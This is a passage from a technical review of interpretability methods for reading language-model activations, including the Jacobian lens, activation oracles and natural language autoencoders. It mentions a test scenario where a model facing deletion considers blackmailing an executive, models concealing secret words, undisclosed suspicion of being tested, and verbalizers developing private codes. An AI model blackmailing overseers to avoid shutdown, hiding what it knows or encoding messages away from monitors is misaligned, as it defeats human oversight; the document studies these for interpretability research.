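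Later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before it needs it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), published at Anthropic's request, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it would be an odd next word, and outputs it several tokens later. Nanda infers from the ablations in the paper's appendix that later tokens account for most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens, since versions restricted to a single position score only slightly better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same variants as fairly consistent with one another. They also told Nanda that even the single-position version gives visibly better readouts in earlier layers, and that their tests may miss this advantage because the same concepts are usually still readable later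 on.

### What it costs to fit

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives in neural networks, gives one row of the Jacobian per backward pass, for all layers and positions. A model with vectors of length 4,096 needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt. Gurnee and colleagues fitted the J-lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but it beat the other two lenses on their tests with only 10 sequences, which require 40,960 backward passes. After fitting, reading a layer takes one matrix multiplication.

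Nanda also fitted a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters. Fitting it with four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, and the lens seemed reasonable on a light check.

Gurnee and colleagues usually stop at the second-to-last layer because including the final block can add noise to the readouts. They suspect this block mostly calibrates the next-token prediction. Nanda also skipped the first four tokens of each prompt, where the activations are unusually large and could dominate an average.

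### The J-space

A ranked list often contains near-duplicates. If "spider" and "spiders" have similar J-lens vectors, both will rank highly even when one concept explains both scores. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also use sparse decomposition, which approximates the activation as a sum of a few J-lens vectors:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the J-lens vectors that the algorithm selects, and $c_i$ is the amount of $v_i$. Suppose the vectors are $(1, 0, 0)$ for "spider", $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ for "spiders" and $(0, 0, 1)$ for "legs", and the activation is $(4, 0, 1)$. The dot products are 4, 3.2 and 1, so the top two tokens are "spider" and "spiders". With $k = 2$, the decomposition is instead 4 times the "spider" vector plus 1 times the "legs" vector, which equals the activation exactly.

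The J-space is the set of all activations one can build in this way for a given $k$, usually at most 25. The limit on $k$ matters because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so without it almost any activation would be some combination of J-lens vectors. The amounts cannot be negative because otherwise the sum could include "minus spider", which is hard to interpret as a concept the model is representing.

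An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation. This component typically accounts for a small part of the activation's variance, and never more than 10 percent at any layer. The J-lens therefore misses most of what the model represents at a given moment, possibly including steps that matter for the answer.

### What the average Jacobian estimates

Why should an average of local derivatives describe a whole activation, which is not a small change? Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, start from the best linear approximation. Let $f(h)$ be the average final-layer vector at the present and later positions, treated as a function of the activation $h$. The straight-line map with the smallest mean squared error has the slope

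$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

This is ordinary linear regression. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ exactly, a result that goes back to the statistician Charles Stein.

In one dimension, the proof uses integration by parts, which gives $\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)]$ for a smooth density $p$, where $s$ is the derivative of $\log p$. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $s(h) = -(h - \mu)/\sigma^2$. Substituting this turns the right-hand side into the covariance of $f(h)$ and $h$ divided by the variance of $h$, which is the slope of the regression of $f(h)$ on $h$.

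The function $f(h) = h^3$ illustrates both the result and its limits. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. But a straight line with slope 3 leaves 6 of the 15 units of variance in $h^3$ unexplained because the function is curved. Yan and colleagues call this nonlinear bias. If $h$ is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 and the regression slope is 0.6. They call the difference between these two slopes non-Gaussian bias.

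In Qwen3-8B, both biases were larger in layers further from the output. This could explain why the J-lens's readouts are noisy in early layers, which are followed by many nonlinear blocks. Yan and colleagues add the squares of the two biases, but one bias measures an error in the output and the other an error in the slope, so I would rely on the trend more than on the total.

Nanda argues that regressions and Jacobians measure different things. A regression finds what tends to appear at the end of the model when "basketball" is present at the current layer, including everything later layers compute from it. A Jacobian measures what the model becomes more likely to output if "basketball" becomes very slightly stronger. This change is too small to set off further processing, so the result stays closer to what the activation contains.

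The two slopes can differ, even though the theorem proves them equal, because two of its assumptions don't hold here. It assumes that activations are Gaussian, but Yan and colleagues measured a departure from that. It also treats the final vector as a function of one activation, but the vector depends on activations at other positions too. Suppose a final value is $y = 2h + 3c$, where $c$ comes from another position and tends to be half of $h$. Raising $h$ by 1 with $c$ held fixed raises $y$ by 2. Regressing $y$ on $h$ alone gives a slope of $2 + 3 \times 0.5 = 3.5$, because $h$ also predicts $c$. The two slopes would differ in this example even if every quantity were Gaussian.

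The theorem explains why an average of derivatives can serve as a readout. This readout need not behave like the tuned lens, for the reason Nanda gives. The tuned lens also matches a different target, the probabilities of the next token rather than the average of final vectors over later positions.

### Keeping only the strongest effects

Yan and colleagues then examined which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. They defined each Jacobian's energy as its size squared and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total energy. In some of these pairs, the two positions were the same or close together. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

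This suggested dropping the weak pairs as noise. On Qwen3-8B, with 200 examples for fitting, they counted how many combinations of layer and position had a known intermediate concept among the top ten tokens:

| Pairs used to fit the lens | Average count over six tasks | Two-hop questions | Multilingual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 | 40.1 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.6 | 15.6 | 38.5 |
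| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 | 48.4 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 | 47.4 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 | 31.6 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 | 33.6 |
| Same position excluded | 15.0 | 16.8 | 30.4 |

Keeping the strongest 10 or 20 percent raised the average by almost a fifth, but it did not improve results on two-hop questions, the task closest to the spider example. The count also rises when a concept appears in more places, whether or not it belongs in all of them.

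In the last two rows, using only the same position lowered the average count by less than a tenth, so later tokens seem to matter less here than Nanda suggests. But Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens in this comparison, and they describe the work as still in progress.

### Which lens finds the hidden step

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. Each concept was a single token that was not in the prompt and differed from the output. They read one chosen position in each prompt and counted a success at $k$ if the concept was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. Their summary score combines the success rates over a range of $k$, and equals 1 if the concept ranks first at some layer in every prompt.

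The J-lens scored highest on all six sets and the tuned lens scored lowest. The tuned lens detected almost none of the concepts on the association and poetry prompts. The next token there was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to rank the concept highly.

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. Because this model is weaker, they had to write new test prompts. The examples below come from the review and from similar prompts in Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*.

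| Prompts | Example of a hidden step | J-lens's lead over the logit lens, Gurnee and colleagues | Replication on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | "Mars", for the colour of the fourth planet | modest | weak; exchanging the answer always worked better |
| Association | "fame", for a woman whom strangers film in shops | modest | low scores, but judged a success |
| Multilingual | "small", for the opposite of "grande" in Spanish | substantial | succeeded |
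| Arithmetic | "seven", in (3 + 4) × 2 | substantial | failed |
| Poetry | "dog", chosen to rhyme with "fog" | substantial | failed |
| Misspellings | "restaurant", for "resturant" | substantial | succeeded |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. On these six sets alone, I would call the result mixed. Only one word counted as correct for each association prompt, and Nanda counted this set as a success after seeing related words near the top. Nanda suspects that the model could answer only easy two-hop questions, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. The failures on arithmetic and poetry may come from mistakes in the setup or from the model's limited ability, but the experiment can't show which.

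Results on small models vary with the test. One comparison used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium (355 million), it did better at only 1 of 23 layers, and by a single place in the ranking. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 changed little. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved its typical rank in early layers from roughly 8,300 to 400, but the logit lens was still far ahead.

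One reply is that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens has less to correct. Another is that the test measures the wrong thing. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens predicts the next token, and the J-lens did worst in most of the network, behind even the logit lens. They consider this an advantage, because a lens that ranks "Mars" first at a layer can't also rank the next token, "red", first there.

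The second reply doesn't account for all the results. At one layer of GPT-2 small, the J-lens also did worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, even though its average includes later positions. On GPT-2 medium, the gap was wider for the later tokens than for the first. Neither test used prompts with known intermediate concepts, so they don't show whether the J-lens would reveal hidden steps in GPT-2, which may be too small to carry out many.

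*The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, does use such prompts, on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The J-lens scored higher than the logit lens, but both scored close to zero on the hardest sets. The J-lens scored 0.039 on poetry and 0.053 on association, compared with 0.031 and 0.003 for the logit lens.

The GPT-2 experiments also show that ranking tests can mislead, because a lens can get a good average rank by always predicting common tokens. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1 percent of entries in the fitted matrix, the J-lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens came first, and all were fillers such as commas. It therefore helps to read the lists as well as score them.

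### Are early layers empty?

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether those layers hold no concepts that the model could put into words, or hold some that the lens can't read.

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda suspected that errors build up as the derivatives pass backwards through many layers. Their R-lens keeps the J-lens's formula but changes how it computes the derivatives. It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant, and does the same for part of the nonlinear function in the feed-forward blocks. Where the model multiplies two quantities, the R-lens also divides the credit between them. If $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, their product is 6, but multiplying each input by its ordinary derivative credits each with 6, for a total of 12, while the R-lens credits each with 3. These changes don't affect the model's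 own output or noticeably change the amount of computation needed.

Some concepts then appear much earlier:

| Token being read | Concept | First layer, J-lens | First layer, R-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | "Japan" | 14 | 2 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | "basketball" | 20 | 4 |
| "aganst" | "against" | never | 4 |

The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models. It did better on the larger ones, by a margin that grew with model size up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). Blank, Bhatia and Nanda conclude that early layers clearly hold readable concepts. Part of the noise therefore comes from the J-lens, as the bias analysis by Yan and colleagues would predict.

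Still, "Japan" may appear at layer 2 only because the model associates it with "sushi", and not yet as a step towards naming the capital. One test of this used 30 two-hop questions. On most models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept from the first half of the layers lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did. This suggests that the early directions do matter for the answer. However, the R-lens matrix is no longer an average of true derivatives, so one can't interpret its scores directly as the effect of a small change.

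Newer evidence also makes it less certain how much a model's representations drift between layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

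This is compatible with the reason for fitting a separate map at each layer, because layers can share directions with one another without sharing them with the unembedding. Suppose the coordinates in the two-coordinate example change places only in the last block. Then $(0, 1)$ means "spider" at every earlier layer, and the logit lens misreads it at each one. If most middle layers do share directions, one fitted map might serve for many of them, and a change in the readout from one layer to the next would be more likely to reflect a change in what the model represents. However, the finding is only approximate, and it is not entirely independent evidence about lenses because Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret the neurons' outputs.

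### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a longer word may appear in its list only as a fragment. When a model's hidden step was "photosynthesis", the closest entry was "phot". For "blackmail" it was "black", which a reader could mistake for the colour. Concepts that have no short name have no entry of their own.

The vocabulary therefore affects what one can find. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each express a whole phrase. Nanda and colleagues found tokens such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean") in the readouts for ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of verse. For the verse, "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. They suspect that English-centred models have similar representations that no single token can name.

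Gurnee and colleagues proposed the template lens for longer words. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that led up to each word without using it. For each word $w$ they averaged the activations at the end of its passages to get $\mu_w$, then computed

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is the difference-of-means probe with a correction for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. On 126 two-hop prompts, the J-lens found far fewer intermediate concepts as their names grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about as accurate.

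Stein's result implies that the template should approximate a J-lens vector under ideal conditions. In practice, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. This supports Nanda's view that estimating a direction from correlations differs from measuring the effect of a change. The template lens can also only return words on its list.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a method, Concept Lens, that doesn't limit the candidates to a fixed list. It takes promising first tokens from the J-lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them into candidates, such as "black hole". It then inserts each candidate into a fixed text, which contains an instruction to remember the concept followed by the unrelated statement that Paris is the capital of France. The activations over that statement, minus their usual values,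 give a direction for the candidate. The method ranks the candidates by how well their directions match the original activation.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 two-hop prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The intended concept reached the top ten in 36.6 percent of cases with the J-lens and 54.5 percent with the R-lens, against 21.7 percent with the template lens. Much of that gap arose because the template lens's candidate list contained only 25.7 percent of the concepts, even after they tripled its length. When they supplied the right concept as a candidate, the J-lens version ranked it in the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the template lens did so in 67.5 to 80.8 percent. Finding candidates is therefore harder than ranking them. They also caution that a prompt may imply a concept that the model never computes, so not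 every miss is an error by the lens.

Preparing the Concept Lens for Qwen3.6-27B took 0.1 hours on one A100 graphics processor, starting from an already fitted J-lens. The reported estimate for the template lens is 20 to 30 A100 hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 to generate the passages.

The oracle lens, also from Gurnee and colleagues, requires much more computation, an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 hours for a single layer. It trains one model to turn phrases into template-like directions, freezes it, and then trains a second model to propose phrases whose directions add up to the activation. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31 percent of the variance on average, after a rescaling that evens out the activation's directions. In one test scenario, an AI system learns that it will be wiped and has the chance to blackmail an executive. At an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off, the J-lens's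 list contained "black", while the oracle lens produced "expose his affair and".

At most tokens, the oracle lens's phrases look like predictions of the text that comes next, but at line breaks and full stops they are more often comments on the situation. At the timestamp of the email announcing the wipe, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", whereas text sampled from Haiku at that point continued with "2 hours ago".

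## Describing a layer's activation in sentences

On the spider prompt, a lens might return "spider", "web" and "legs", while a verbalizer could write that the model is recalling how many legs a spider has. Some methods get such sentences from the unmodified model, and others train a model to write them.

### Patching an activation into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, got models to describe their own activations without any further training. They ran a model on a source prompt and recorded the activation $h_i^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. They then ran a second prompt that invites a description, such as "Tell me facts about X", and replaced the activation at "X":

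$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

The stars mark the layer and position in the second run, and $f$ is a simple map that often leaves the vector unchanged. The remaining layers continue from the inserted vector, and the model writes its answer. This method therefore uses activation patching to produce the readout, inserting the vector into a run on a different prompt.

The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases of this method. Both move the activation straight to the last layer, where only the unembedding remains, and they differ only in $f$. Inserting the activation at an earlier layer gives the model more layers in which to put it into words. In one example, descriptions of activations from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great" referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and finally to Alexander. Across 12 tasks that required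 extracting a fact about something, the method beat trained probes on six and roughly matched them on five.

The extra computation also makes the result harder to interpret. The second run receives only the activation from the source prompt, but its later layers can add information. Suppose an activation holds only "animal that spins webs". When prompted for the animal's name, the second run could still produce "spider" by making an inference that the first run never made. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the later computation can decode the information from the activation.

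### Models trained to answer questions about activations

Fine-tuning makes a model much better at reading activations. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains a model on triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. The activations come from prompts with a known attribute, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and a question might be about the assistant's tone. According to Barez and colleagues, another language model writes both the prompts and the question-answer pairs.

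Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training in the hope of getting a model that could answer any question about an activation. They added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it receives. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation $v_i$. After the second layer, they add the activation to the vector $h_i$ at its placeholder:

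$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The added vector always has the same length as $h_i$, so activations from different layers need no separate calibration. Training on about a million examples took 10 hours of H100 time for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours of H200 time for Llama-3.3-70B.

One test used models each trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. An oracle trained only on the original model's activations identified the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow hidden, encoded instructions, the oracle succeeded in 59 percent of cases and the best earlier method in 52 percent.

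### Text inversion

In about 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracle's task is to give words near a given position. An oracle can therefore learn to rebuild the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) calls this text inversion. On the spider prompt, an oracle could recover the words "spins webs" and infer the spider from those words.

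*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) describes three tasks on which recovering nearby text would not help. The released Qwen3 oracles scored at or near chance on all of them. In the arithmetic task, the oracle had to predict an answer before the target model wrote it. It gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including those whose true answers were 138 and −8,369. Another task used identical phrases, such as "That means we only need to", taken from problems that either contained all the necessary information or lacked some. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of 54 cases. On the last task, detecting when a model had changed its answer to please the user, the oracle's AUC was 0.60.

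Vagueness was a separate problem, affecting 49.4 percent of the answers in one set of 77. The oracles did better on some tasks closer to their training. For example, they detected a slight push towards a pirate persona before it appeared in the target model's text.

Some of these weaknesses look fixable. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "no" to every yes-or-no question. On a sycophancy task, this led to an accuracy of 0.50, but the scores for "yes" and "no" still separated the cases with an AUC of 0.83. This finding only partly addresses the earlier result, which was already measured by AUC, though on only 20 prompts.

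Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. They wrote new questions about what the target model would go on to write in its reasoning, and chose questions that the text so far did not answer. They supplied activations from five adjacent layers, used text the target model generated, and injected the activations more strongly. Together, these changes raised the score on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. They still call the gains in capability marginal and consider the more specific answers the larger benefit.

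Sampling several answers also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed, 19.4 percent of the items remained, and accuracy on those was 94.3 percent.

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied oracles that could no longer name a particular concept after further fine-tuning. The original oracle could still name it, and a linear probe could decode it inside the fine-tuned one. Removing some of the fine-tuned oracle's middle-to-late layers restored the answer, so the paper attributes the failure to the step that turns the representation into an output word.

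### Natural language autoencoders

To train an oracle, someone must know the right answers to the training questions. The question can also suggest an answer. For example, if a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They ask no question and check whether the description is enough to rebuild the activation.

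A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer $V$ receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$, usually four or five short passages. The reconstructor $R$ contains only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It takes $z$ as its input text and outputs a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

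$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning instead, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to its initial style.

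That initial style comes from a warm start, in which both copies trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of text snippets. Claude was instructed to focus on what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved, since the loss does not require the text to be readable or true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

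$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. After the warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. All three worked on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

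The descriptions also became more informative during training, as another model given only the descriptions got better at answering five kinds of question about the text or the target model's behaviour. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 version's rise from 83 to 86 percent on classification. A model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so these tests are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are needed.

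Text inversion is possible here too, and the descriptions sometimes quote the prompt. Two later results show that they also contain information that isn't in the prompt. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied released verbalizers, unchanged, to models that each conceal a different word. They compared positions where the text was identical across models, so text inversion could not explain differences between the descriptions. The descriptions named the model's own word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another model's word at most 2.8 percent.

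Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B about a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. With almost all of 32 phrasings, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage of using descriptions may disappear in stronger models.

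### Editing a description and changing the model

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". At the line break, the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the activation:

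$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

At strengths $\alpha$ of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where the NLA operated on the layer in which earlier research had located the plan.

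An edit containing "mouse" might only make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through the public interface.

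### Identifying an activation without describing it

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), had the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction can't support such a reading. Their argument has three premises:

1. A description is faithful only if the role it gives the activation is the role the activation plays in producing the output.
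2. The reconstruction score depends only on the distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one.
3. To make that distance small, a description must pick out the right vector, but it need not be right about what the vector does.

A false description of an activation can therefore score as well as a true one. For the spider prompt, a description might be "The text concerns an animal that spins webs, and the model is recalling how many legs it has." The reconstructor could perhaps rebuild nearly all of the activation from the first clause. If so, changing the second clause to "the model is recalling what it eats" would barely affect the score.

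The first two premises are hard to dispute, since one is a definition and the other follows from the loss. The third depends on how closely truth and reconstruction are correlated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The trend was noisy, and all the claims concerned the input text. Deleting false claims related to the text also hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the score rewards closeness rather than truth.

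Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits to "rabbit" and "rewarded" changed the model's behaviour as the words suggested, but point out that this evidence came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. They also offer a weaker interpretation of the reward experiment, in which the edit acted like a new instruction about even numbers, whether or not the model had a belief about its reward.

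NLAs are therefore useful for proposing hypotheses that an experiment can test. The difficulty is greatest when no experiment can check a hypothesis directly. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in more than 5 percent of transcripts. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of how artificial the prompt looks would change in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

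### How much of a description is false

Statements about the prompt are easier to check. For a text on Korean historical records, an NLA description named a source that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. They found that statements about themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens.

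Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often descriptions from four released NLAs for open models make claims that the source text doesn't support, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. A judge model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76.3 and 92.6 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Some unsupported claims may still be right about the activation, since a model can plan to rhyme with "rabbit" before anything in the text shows it. Even so, these rates are too high to put much trust in any single detail of a description.

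Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs of their own and found that the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. In the Claude versions, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat. The target models and judges differed, so both results may be right, but neither shows the decline in such claims that one would expect if true claims raised the reconstruction score.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested the third premise more directly by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative. On a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement noticeably worsened reconstruction for only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the method detected that topic only 28 percent of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but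 collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mainly on the gist.

In a synthetic setting where the true content was known exactly, Dingeto found that the verbalizer used private codes, which were false words that its own reconstructor had come to depend on. With an independently trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little evidence of hidden codes in the Claude versions, because paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced accuracy only slightly. But both changes can leave a false name intact, so their test could miss a code of this kind.

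### Rewarding more than the average

One proposed remedy changes the reward. Suppose that a description is compatible with several unit-length activations $H$, whose average is $\mu$. The best single guess of length 1 then has the expected error

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert H - u \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

The reward for a description depends only on the average of the activations that fit it. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the average is 0 and the error is 2. A description that correctly narrows this to "left or right" still leaves an average of 0, so the reward is no higher.

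Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to estimate the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the reconstructor can use the description "horizontal" to identify the original as "right". The verbalizer's reward increases with how much its description helps the reconstructor across a range of noise levels.

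| Target model | Unsupported claims, released NLA | Standard training by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard and Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2%, 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5%, 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points compared with standard training, with almost no loss of classification accuracy. Most claims were still unsupported. The new reward also measures how well a description predicts the activation, so a false phrase can still increase the reward if it improves the prediction.

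### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target model instead. It adds small linear classifiers that predict chosen facts from an intermediate activation, and trains them together with the model on the sum of the usual next-token loss and a weighted classifier loss. In Pythia-160M, the chosen facts were which of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. Newly trained probes could then decode these facts with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. Any worsening in next-word prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

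RECAP only partly helped a new verbalizer, whose stated words were correct 44 to 46 percent of the time, up from about 6 percent. The probe was more accurate and could also be used to check the verbalizer, ranking true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance, and the improvement fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. It also makes facts decodable without making the model use them, and in Dingeto's tests, patching the activation barely changed the model's behaviour.

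### Reading several layers at once

A standard NLA works on a single layer, but the step of interest may occur at another. Bazzani and Mossing trained one on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. For six of the secret-keeping models, it identified the secret word more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24. They then built a version that receives all 28 layers from 8 to 35 but still reconstructs only layer 24. It detected more from early layers than the single-layer version and did about as well or better on the other tests. Another version adds a weighted mixture of the activations at earlier positions.

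To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing ended training with 50 rounds in which a judge model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. The checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

One test resembles the spider question. Qwen3-8B had to answer mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. Scores rose during the first 100 training rounds and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. Perhaps naming the technique did little to help reconstruct the activation, so training replaced it with details that helped more. The NLA with the best reconstruction score may therefore not be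 the best one for finding hidden reasoning steps.

### Sentences compared with word lists

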